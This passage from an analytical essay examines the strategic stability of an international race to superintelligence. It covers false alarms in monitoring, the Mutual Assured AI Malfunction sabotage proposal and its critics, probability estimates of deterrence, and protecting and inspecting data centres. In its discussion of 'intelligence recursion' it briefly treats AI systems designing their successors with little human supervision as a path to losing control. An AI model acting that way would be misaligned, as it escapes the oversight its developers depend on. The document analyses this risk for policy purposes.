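On the payoffs used earlier in Schelling's matrix, a state that expects to lose little by being left behind can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance, so it ignores the alarm. A state that expects near-total disempowerment can tolerate only a 4.8 per cent chance, so the same alarm makes it attack, either by striking the rival's programme or by rushing for a decisive lead of its own. In more than five out of six such attacks, the rival will have been doing nothing unusual.

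The rival can do this calculation too. Even if it holds back, it faces a 10 per cent chance each year that a false alarm will make the frightened state attack. If its own tolerance is also 4.8 per cent, it does better to attack without waiting for an alarm. In Schelling's terms, the false alarms alone raise P above the limit, so two states with these fears and these monitors would both attack at the start, before either had detected anything.

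A second check would help a great deal if it was as accurate as the first and its errors were independent. A second alarm would raise the chance of a real breakout from 15.5 to about 62 per cent, and an all-clear would bring it back down to 2 per cent, which even the frightened state can tolerate. About 78 per cent of first alarms would be followed by an all-clear. But independence is hard to achieve, because two agencies that watch chip deliveries may both mistake deliveries to the same cloud service for a race to superintelligence.

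### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter for Perry World House, Sarah Kreps takes the unusual view that, because of this uncertainty, faster progress towards AGI might make war less likely. She starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the *security dilemma*, in which states that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, and their responses alarm the other side. She blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. AI makes the problem worse because rivals cannot count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles.

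Kreps therefore considers the ambiguous period before AGI the most dangerous time, and it would be very long, since she expected AGI in 15 to 30 years. She proposes shortening it while letting governments and companies see enough of one another's progress to form similar expectations. For instance, they could publish evaluations or let others track their computing and energy use, without revealing their designs. She also hopes AGI itself would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanction, but concedes that forecasting errors could cause escalation if leaders trusted the forecasts too much.

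The monitoring example supports Kreps's concern about duration. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one is 27 per cent over three ambiguous years and 65 per cent over ten.

However, speed also makes each alarm more believable. If the chance of a breakout in any given year is, say, 10 per cent instead of 2, the same alarm raises it to 50 per cent, the threshold at which even the relaxed state would attack. The frightened state would attack before any alarm. There would also be less time for the second check that could clear up most false alarms. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still produced a wide range of estimates.

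Much of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness rather than speed, and a fast race may not stay open. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, notes that companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, whereas by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition. Kreps recognises that states have a similar problem, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind. She thinks China might prefer secrecy. Inspections could reduce that risk, but both sides would have to agree to them first.

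The events of late 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI published its loss record despite the drawbacks, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. But Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence about its acceleration, and these were two American companies, neither of which has to fear a military attack by the other. Openness also didn't bring the agreement that Kreps hopes for, since people looking at the same curves disagreed about whether they showed a lasting acceleration. If progress continues at the rate METR estimated, the ambiguous period may be short, and governments would then have to interpret their alarms quickly and without the openness that Kreps assumed.

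## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments decide in advance to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and tell their rivals so. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

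### From spying to open attack

The proposal starts from the idea that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival can control it. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its allies. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they can't tell which outcome to expect. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the proposal for general readers, gives the example of China nearing superintelligence first and the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Most later discussion reverses the roles, because the United States is ahead.

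Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the trigger for action should be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They think a recursion is the most plausible way for a small lead to become overwhelming. It is also a likely way to lose control, since the systems would be designing their successors with very little supervision.

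A state that saw a rival approaching a recursion would respond in steps. It would already be spying on the rival's project. It might then interfere covertly, for example by degrading a training run, before moving to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI could follow. These steps give the rival several chances to back down. They also suit the saboteur, which doesn't know in advance how much force it will need.

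The racing state is expected to foresee this and give up the race, because there is little point in paying for a project that others will wreck before it is finished. Both sides could still develop AI slowly, each able to watch and damage the other's work.

Left to itself, this could easily go wrong, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend measures to steady it. Governments should

- tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond,
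- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people,
- avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival would take for preparation to break out, and
- work towards inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no new treaty, but that a more stable one would include verification and enforcement.

### A forecast and a recommendation

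The proposal combines a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects, whether or not anyone advises them to, with a recommendation that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it orderly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which of the two they were being asked to accept. A defender of the proposal admitted in the comments that it could have been clearer, and suggested that both were intended. On this reading, data centres are easy to attack today, and states should keep them that way even if technology makes it possible to hide or scatter them.

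The forecast relies on what states could do and would want to do, since there is no public record of a state sabotaging a rival's project to keep it from superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why we don't already see threats or sabotage beyond export controls. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence. One answer is that nobody has started a recursion, but that becomes less convincing as companies report that AI is speeding up their own research. Another is that successful covert sabotage might never become public.

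No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM in 2026. The nearest thing to an official voice was Jacob Stokes, whose call for Washington to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres drew attention that September. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) identifies him as a former national security adviser from the Obama administration, and he does not speak for the present one. Stokes also warned that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to a French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Such contingency planning differs from MAIM, which requires the rival to know about the threat beforehand.

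The recommendation depends heavily on whether the forecast is right. Critics say that MAIM could lead to attacks based on poor intelligence, and that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They say MAIM only gives structure to a conflict that is coming anyway. This is a good reply if states would attack anyway. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that war over AGI is unlikely, urging governments to prepare sabotage could create much of the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

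### Acting before the rival succeeds

Nuclear deterrence and MAIM both rely on a threat, but the threats work differently at almost every step:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What provokes a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| **How the other side finds out** | Radar and satellites | Spying, inspection and inference |
| **When it responds** | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
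| **What the response does** | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or wrecks the project |
| **What it loses by waiting** | Little, if its forces can survive | Perhaps its only chance to respond |

The last row is the most important. A state with a secure second strike can wait to see whether a warning is real, but a saboteur loses its chance once the rival has finished its superintelligence, so a government that is unsure has a reason to act early. Schelling wanted to make early strikes unattractive, whereas MAIM depends on them. Mazarr therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

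Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, and write that the comparison was only a teaching aid. They describe MAIM as preemption, like the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though strictly speaking both are preventive rather than preemptive. The Iranian example doesn't help their case much. Iran could not retaliate as China could, and it responded to the bombing by suspending cooperation with inspectors, whereas MAIM is supposed to lead to more inspection.

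Sabotaging a rival's data centres does not protect a state's own, so the pressure to strike early comes from the fear that the rival will reach superintelligence. The rival also has a reason to hurry because, as Mazarr points out, it could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence before anyone struck.

Cold War arms controllers generally wanted each country's weapons to be safe and its cities vulnerable, so that neither side could win by striking first and both had a lot to lose. Under MAIM, by contrast, the data centres that give a state its power are also the targets its rival threatens. If the state fortifies them, its rival can't easily tell whether it is protecting its economy or preparing a bid for AI dominance.

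Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. Two of these are that the victim knows who attacked and can still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, convincingly, that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage can set a project back even if nobody learns who did it. However, they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage does this poorly because engineers may blame a ruined training run on a software bug.

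### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis takes a more systematic approach. Drawing on the general literature on deterrence, he sets out seven conditions that a threat should meet and tests MAIM against each. Hendrycks and Khoja did not answer him point by point, but their essay contains something like a reply to every doubt:

| Condition | Abecassis's doubt | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
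| **The rival can't succeed without crossing the line** | A recursion may be too late a line | Inspections would allow earlier lines |
| **Others can monitor the line** | Even developers struggle to predict what a new model can do | Spying works today, and inspections can follow |
| **Both sides know where it is** | Progress is gradual, with no obvious moment to act | Ambiguity can deter, and talks can reduce it |
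| **The threatener is able to act** | Sabotage would probably only delay a project | Data centres and chip supply chains are fragile |
| **The threatener is willing to act** | Open attacks risk war | States will come to see sabotage as self-defence |
| **The cost outweighs the prize** | A delay is a small price for a chance at dominance | The threat can slow and redirect even a determined racer |
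| **The rival weighs costs and benefits** | Fear or ambition may make leaders reckless | Nuclear deterrence survived similar strains |

These replies vary in strength. The hardest questions are whether sabotage would work, whether it would deter the racer, whether it would start a war, and whether anyone could tell when to begin it.

### Hundreds of targets

The first detailed criticism came from the RAND Corporation within days of the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. As Mazarr restates the objection, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

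Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects are unusually exposed to sabotage. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. The projects also depend on a few chip suppliers, which a powerful state could block for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing company would rather spend on its models.

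A capable state could probably do a lot of damage to an AI project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they can go back to the last good one. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An AI company's chips are spread over many sites with different equipment, and its engineers could stop a similar attack from spreading by switching off the power. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that cloud providers can shift customers' work between regions more or less seamlessly, though moving a giant training run would be harder.

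Growth also shortens the setback from an attack. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the supply of new chips alone. Deliveries over the next year would equal the stock before the attack, so the country would be back to that level in about eleven months. A project that needed twice that stock would be about six months late. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to keep attacking or cut off the supply of chips. Many of those chips come from Taiwan, and China needs some of them too.

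In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both slowed down, but neither stopped. Although he admits the sample is small, he had not yet seen a game in which even physical attacks halted AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback argument is that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, if it holds for some years until states can agree on something more stable. That is a considerably lower standard, and a few well-used years might be worth a lot. But sabotage could also spoil those years if the victim spent them rebuilding in secret, as Iraq did after 1981.

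### What a racer has to lose

Rehman and colleagues made a second objection that does not depend on how well sabotage works. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers an attack, so it might as well defy the threat.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let winning the race be worth 100, and let a state that is sabotaged lose both its chance of winning and some extra amount, through damage to its economy or wider hostilities. The table shows how likely successful sabotage must be before the state does better to hold back:

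| Extra cost of being sabotaged | If holding back is worth 0 | If holding back is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 25 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% |

The top-left figure illustrates the RAND objection. If a state gets nothing for holding back and loses only the project if it is sabotaged, only certain sabotage will deter it. One way to lower the figure is to make sabotage hurt more. Strategists call this deterrence by *punishment*, as opposed to deterrence by *denial*, which only makes the project less likely to succeed. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, and that this would make it far more dangerous. The other way is to make holding back more attractive. In this example, offering a state half the prize for restraint has the same effect as threatening it with a loss as large as the whole prize.

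Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the second way when they argue that states would prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race. They add that a threat can change how a state races even if it doesn't stop the state from racing. If the threat is tied specifically to recursion, a racer may choose slower methods that keep people involved. It will also have to spend money on defence, and if it continues despite repeated warnings, it will have revealed its intentions. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might hold back from a gamble even if the average payoff favoured it. The objection therefore shows that sabotage alone is a weak deterrent, but not that MAIM would have no effect.

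### The risk of a wider war

The threat of retaliation can deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that living with an American superintelligence is less dangerous than trying to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that vague threats can deter, because American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if vague threats protect the power grid, the United States could use them to protect its data centres too, and MAIM would be much less effective against the country that is furthest ahead.

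Physical attacks would be even more dangerous. China would probably use long-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and Oscar Delaney notes in his later essay for IAPS that Americans watching a launch could not be sure the warheads were conventional. *Against racing to AGI*, which generally prefers deterrence to racing, warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical, which would leave missiles as the only threat and make the regime dangerously unstable. MAIM is therefore safest while AI companies are easy to hack. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so companies would need security that stops criminals but not a hostile intelligence service.

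The disagreement is partly about what counts as aggression. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that bombing a data centre, unlike training a model, is not currently normal behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

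Attitudes to attacking data centres may already be shifting. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran then published a list of dozens more American-owned targets. Because they were wartime reprisals, however, the strikes did not make peacetime attacks on data centres any more acceptable.

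### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. A developer can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call the salami-slicing problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say their threshold is a recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, which is more definite than "AGI", a threshold they agree would be useless. Still, a company could automate almost all of its research and keep a few people to approve the results, and its government could truthfully deny that the research was fully autonomous.

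The line may also come too late. Abecassis thinks a recursion might run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. That might be enough for a government that was already certain and had its sabotage ready. But METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic without settling how fast the company was moving. A foreign government would first have to judge this from outside, then work through the steps of escalation.

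Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that precise lines are unnecessary, since laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct work well enough. Delaney adds that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. These examples show that ambiguity can deter, but in both of them everyone can see the act itself, and only the response is in doubt. In AI, the act is in doubt as well. Ambiguity may then restrain a cautious developer while leaving a nervous rival free to decide that almost anything has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore does not remove the danger that Rehman and colleagues feared, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

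Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. While security stays poor, spies may learn enough to make the first threats believable without inspections. Otherwise, he thinks, a state would have to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, which looks like blackmail.

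Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both, though stopping there would delay some of AI's benefits. His MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In that plan, states first agree on the rule and then threaten to enforce it, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to bring about the agreement. They accept that if recursion proves too late a line, inspections would let states commit to earlier ones. That concedes a good deal to Abecassis, but it leaves open how a state would get inspectors in before it has a believable threat.

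Mazarr rejects the search for a line because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that would justify an attack. He would have the two powers promise not to attack each other's programmes. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that anyone would gain a large lead, since China was then only about six months behind. The defender in their comments replied that the lead should be measured in capability rather than time, and that six months could be a very large gap if progress became fast enough. On this view, stealing a rival's model also counts as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap without breaking anything.

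### Delaney's one in four

In December 2025, eight months after the sceptical article he wrote with Peter Wildeford, Delaney put numbers on the forecast. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates

- a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence,
- a 60 per cent chance that, if so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and
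- a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

He gives reasons why none of the figures is near 0 or 100. China watches American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so it could take China by surprise. China has a strong motive to act, but it would fear retaliation and might expect to catch up by copying. The American public would want to avoid a nuclear war and cares little about dominance, but hawks might prevail, or the US government might think China was bluffing.

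The result changes a good deal if the estimates do:

| Estimate changed | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| **China expects disempowerment (70%)** | 18% | 32% |
| **China acts (60%)** | 17% | 34% |
| **The United States yields (60%)** | 17% | 34% |
| **All three** | 8% | 58% |

No single change to the estimates would make the forecast likely. Even if China were certain to act, the total would reach only 42 per cent. Delaney notes that the estimates also tend to move together, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight. If the chance of the Americans yielding fell to 40 per cent, and the chance of an attack fell to 40 per cent as a result, the total would be 11 per cent.

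The 25 per cent figure is closer to the chance that sabotage forces a slowdown than to the chance that the threat of it does, because Delaney's second step requires attacks that cause a delay. If the United States held back because it foresaw such attacks, deterrence would have worked perfectly, but the step would count as a failure.

The same estimates also imply how often MAIM would go badly:

| What happens | Chance |
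|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not yield | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States yields | 25% |

For every three cases in which sabotage leads to a slowdown, there are two in which an attack on American AI succeeds but the American government won't back down. War is most likely in these confrontations, though not all of them would end in war. If the chance that China acts rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the chance of a slowdown would rise from 25 to 34 per cent, and the chance of a confrontation from 17 to 22 per cent.

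The recommendation depends on whether that trade is worth making, which Delaney does not try to settle. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chances of keeping superintelligence under control, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks control is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks control is likely even without one would see less reason to.

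These views lead to opposite advice about data centres. According to Delaney, people who want MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival can look inside and, if necessary, sabotage them without using missiles. Those who want the United States to race instead should fortify and disperse its data centres, and commit the country to severe retaliation against any attacker.

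## Protection, inspection and crisis communication

Long before data centres existed, governments had to decide how well to protect their forces and how much to show a rival. In the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that follows the paper on surprise attack, Schelling asked which weapons two enemies should want each other to keep. He cared more about how many weapons would survive an attack, whereas most disarmament schemes aimed to reduce the number of weapons, especially the most horrifying ones. Two hundred bombers that no attacker can reach may deter as well as two thousand that each have a 10 per cent chance of survival.

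This led him to some odd preferences. A weapon that could kill a great many people but couldn't hit a missile base seemed to him profoundly defensive, because its owner would gain nothing by using it first. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets learned how, but that Americans should perhaps hope the search failed. He even saw an advantage in Soviet submarines that the United States couldn't find, since a government sure it can strike back has less reason to launch in a panic.

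### Why fewer missiles can be more dangerous

Suppose that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack if it is to deter one, and that each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying its target. Schelling worked out how many missiles the attacker would need:

| Missiles on each side | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacker's missiles per target |
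|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | One half | About 200 | 1 |
| 400 | Three quarters | About 800 | 2 |
| 800 | Seven eighths | About 2,400 | 3 |

Each extra missile aimed at a target halves the target's chance of survival. If a treaty limited both sides to 200 missiles, either could reduce the other to the danger point with the missiles the treaty allowed it. Under a limit of 800, a side that cheated would first have to build and hide another 1,600. The lower limit therefore makes both cheating and striking first more tempting.

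Schelling warned that the example was too simple to justify an arms race, and used it only to show that each limit needs its own analysis. One simplification is that each missile can destroy at most one other. Later missiles carried several warheads, and with ten on each, 240 missiles could strike as many targets as 2,400 single-warhead missiles.

Limits on AI could have a similar drawback. A treaty that gathered each country's AI chips at a few declared sites would make them easier to inspect but also easier to attack. Suppose a project can continue as long as one site survives, and an attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying any given site. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 64 per cent chance of destroying a project with two sites and an 11 per cent chance of destroying one with ten.

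### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller describes three approaches to preventing an attack on an AI programme. A state can protect the programme so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward its rival so that tolerating the programme seems better than attacking it.

Protection includes

- active defences, which stop an attack before it arrives,
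- concealment and deception, which keep the attacker from aiming well,
- hardening, which helps the target withstand a hit, and
- redundancy and the ability to rebuild, which limit how much any one hit matters.

Each target needs a different kind of hardening. Concrete may protect a data centre from a missile, but it can't stop a hacker from attacking software or a foreign agent from bribing or killing a researcher. An attacker can look for the weakest point, so a state may spend a great deal on protecting most of its programme and gain little. It also has to spend the money and accept slower progress beforehand, whether or not anyone ever attacks. Mueller adds that protection deters only if the attacker has something to lose by trying. A rival that risks almost nothing and needs few resources to try a cyberattack may do so even if it will probably fail.

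Mueller also counts a first strike on a rival's means of attack as protection, since it too lowers the chance that the rival's attack will succeed. Between the United States and China, such a strike could start the war it was meant to prevent.

Threats of retaliation are cheaper, because the United States and China already have large armed forces. They work best against large, open attacks. A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a laggard, which might willingly lose its own data centres if the leader lost better ones. The leader therefore has to threaten something the laggard values more, and the laggard may doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat over a small or ambiguous act of sabotage. Both countries would benefit from getting better at tracing covert attacks.

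These approaches can conflict. Some proposals would reassure a rival by leaving data centres open to attack rather than protecting them. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but increase its ability to attack. Mueller thinks most protective measures create less conflict of this kind, because a spare power supply or a better firewall does little to help its owner attack anyone. He also advises a leader with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, but admits that the US government has fairly little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to attract investors.

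Mueller has since co-written a strategy that relies mainly on protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper published in April, draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. "Rideout" is nuclear jargon for a force's ability to absorb an attack and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. They don't aim to win the race or to slow it down.

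Mazarr's similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with pledges not to attack, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He wants dispersed and hardened AI facilities and a broad ability to retaliate to serve the same purpose as a secure second strike. But the plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually, while Frelinger and Mueller try not to depend on any such forecast.

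The two parts of AGI Rideout address different fears. Resilient data centres reduce what China could gain by attacking, while counters to Chinese AI weapons reduce what the United States would lose if China got ahead. The counters may matter more, because a state with less to lose can tolerate a much higher risk that its rival will rush. But if only the United States has them, China has as much to fear as before. Schelling's reasoning about submarines implies that Americans should be willing to see China develop such counters too.

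### Whether a safer project makes a safer race

An invented example shows how protecting an AI project can change the form of an attack without preventing it. Take the most alarmed leader from the earlier discussion of preventive attack, who sees a 90 per cent chance that the rival's AGI would be decisive and a 90 per cent chance that the rival would then use it to ruin the leader's country. Ruin and a general war would each cost 100, and even a contained attack would cost 2. At first, a cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 2 per cent chance of starting a general war. For a missile strike, the chances are 80 and 30 per cent. The table shows how much better or worse each attack is than waiting:

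| What the rival has protected | Cyberattack | Missile strike | What the leader chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | +37 | +33 | Cyberattack |
| **Its networks** | +4 | +33 | Missile strike |
| **Its networks and its sites** | +4 | −8 | Cyberattack |

In the middle row, better network security has cut a cyberattack's chance of success to 10 per cent. The leader attacks with missiles instead, which raises the risk of a general war from 2 to 30 per cent. In the last row, the rival has also hardened and dispersed its sites, so a missile strike has only a 30 per cent chance of success. The leader goes back to a cyberattack, which will probably fail, because it has little to lose by trying.

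Partial protection can therefore be worse than none, which is a reason to protect the sites as well as the networks, or to protect the sites first. This applies mainly to leaders who are already very afraid of the rival's AGI, since a leader who saw little danger in it would not attack in any of the three cases.

A fortified data centre is also harder to interpret than a submarine, because a government would protect it in much the same way whether it feared an attack or planned a breakout. If it did plan a breakout, effective protection would also make the breakout harder to stop.

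Concealment is the form of protection hardest to combine with inspection, because it works only while the rival doesn't know what is there. Hardening and redundancy can work even if the rival knows where every site is. A state could spread its computing over many declared sites, or place some of it in allied countries, and still let others count the chips. Its rival could then see roughly how large the programme was without being able to destroy it in a single attack. The rival still couldn't tell whether a breakout was under way, so protection alone cannot settle its fears.

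### What inspection would have to show

Schelling gave two tests for an inspection system: how well it catches a state that is trying to hide something, and how well it helps an innocent state prove its innocence. A radar network might miss a bomber trying to slip past, yet work well for a bomber whose crew wanted the other side to see it turn back.

An inspector looking for an AI breakout would have to establish how many advanced chips a state has, whether any are at secret sites, what the declared ones are used for, and how much of the AI research is automated. Counting chips is the easiest of these. To judge how much of the research is automated, the inspector would have to understand how the developer works, and perhaps see the methods that a rival would most like to steal.

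Schelling knew that inspection could expose weaknesses in the forces it was meant to safeguard. High winds from a hurricane once disabled a very large share of America's B-36 bombers, then its main means of retaliation. It would have been more dangerous for Soviet inspectors to report that such an accident had just happened than for the Soviets to know only that such accidents happen. An inspector at a data centre might likewise learn that its backup power had failed.

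In the Perry World House collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls in this zone if its military and civilian uses look alike and it is built into much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell the uses apart, but a close look reveals too much. Nuclear power is not built into other systems in this way, so an inspector inside a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks and aircraft. By contrast, an inspector checking how a general AI model is used might need its algorithms, its training data and details of where the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

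One proposal would make military AI easy to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to lift heavy loads. These differences made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody introduced them to help inspectors.

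Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might require military AI to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or record its reasoning in a form auditors could follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join to win government contracts, to avoid being shut out of markets, or because governments would pay part of their compliance costs.

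The proposal could make armed drones and missiles easier to monitor, but it would do less about a race to AGI. A watermark identifies a marked system as military, but an unmarked system could still be dangerous, and the one that rivals fear most might come from a civilian company. Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. They also assume that no state could keep a secret lead for long. If both assumptions are right, states have much less reason to attack a rival's project anyway, so the plan is weakest when they most fear a first strike.

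### How far anyone has tested verification

Inspectors can check a training run without watching all of it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe a method in which the developer gives the inspector the training data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspector repeats some stretches of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies. If a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the record, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry.

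Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud caught a range of attempted forgeries, but they used small language models such as GPT-2, from 2019. Their method also requires giving the inspector the model and its data, which a company would not willingly hand to a foreign government. A genuine record of one training run does not reveal another run at an undeclared site.

Finding undeclared sites requires keeping track of the chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in from the time its messages took to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software might help catch smugglers, but it would not reveal what a chip was computing. China would also have reason to distrust an American company's tracking software, and Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia that summer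 about possible back doors in Nvidia's chips.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 came closer to a real inspection, but Anthropic had invited the METR staff and could redact what they published. Inspectors from a rival state would get less help and would need to be harder to fool. Rival governments do not appear to have tried any of these methods on each other.

Even an inspection method that worked might not calm a race at every stage, because, as Tan argues, a laggard may rush if it learns that it is about to lose. Inspection would therefore be more useful if it began early, while neither side expected the other to win soon.

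### What words can settle in a crisis

If a nuclear weapon had exploded by accident at a Soviet base, Schelling thought it might have been enough for Moscow to send a quick message saying that it knew the explosion was an accident and did not blame the United States. It would be much harder to explain a fleet of bombers heading north with a message alone. To turn back two fleets that had each alarmed the other side, the governments would have to find a sequence of withdrawals that never left either side dangerously exposed, and each would have to see that the other was complying. They might have only hours to arrange this.

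Schelling therefore wanted inspection systems to have spare capacity. If the superpowers sent inspectors to monitor a nuclear test ban, for example, the inspectors should have the transport, radios and training to help in an unrelated crisis. In an emergency, a state that wants to prove it isn't preparing to attack may accept inspections it would normally refuse, but training inspectors and installing equipment takes time.

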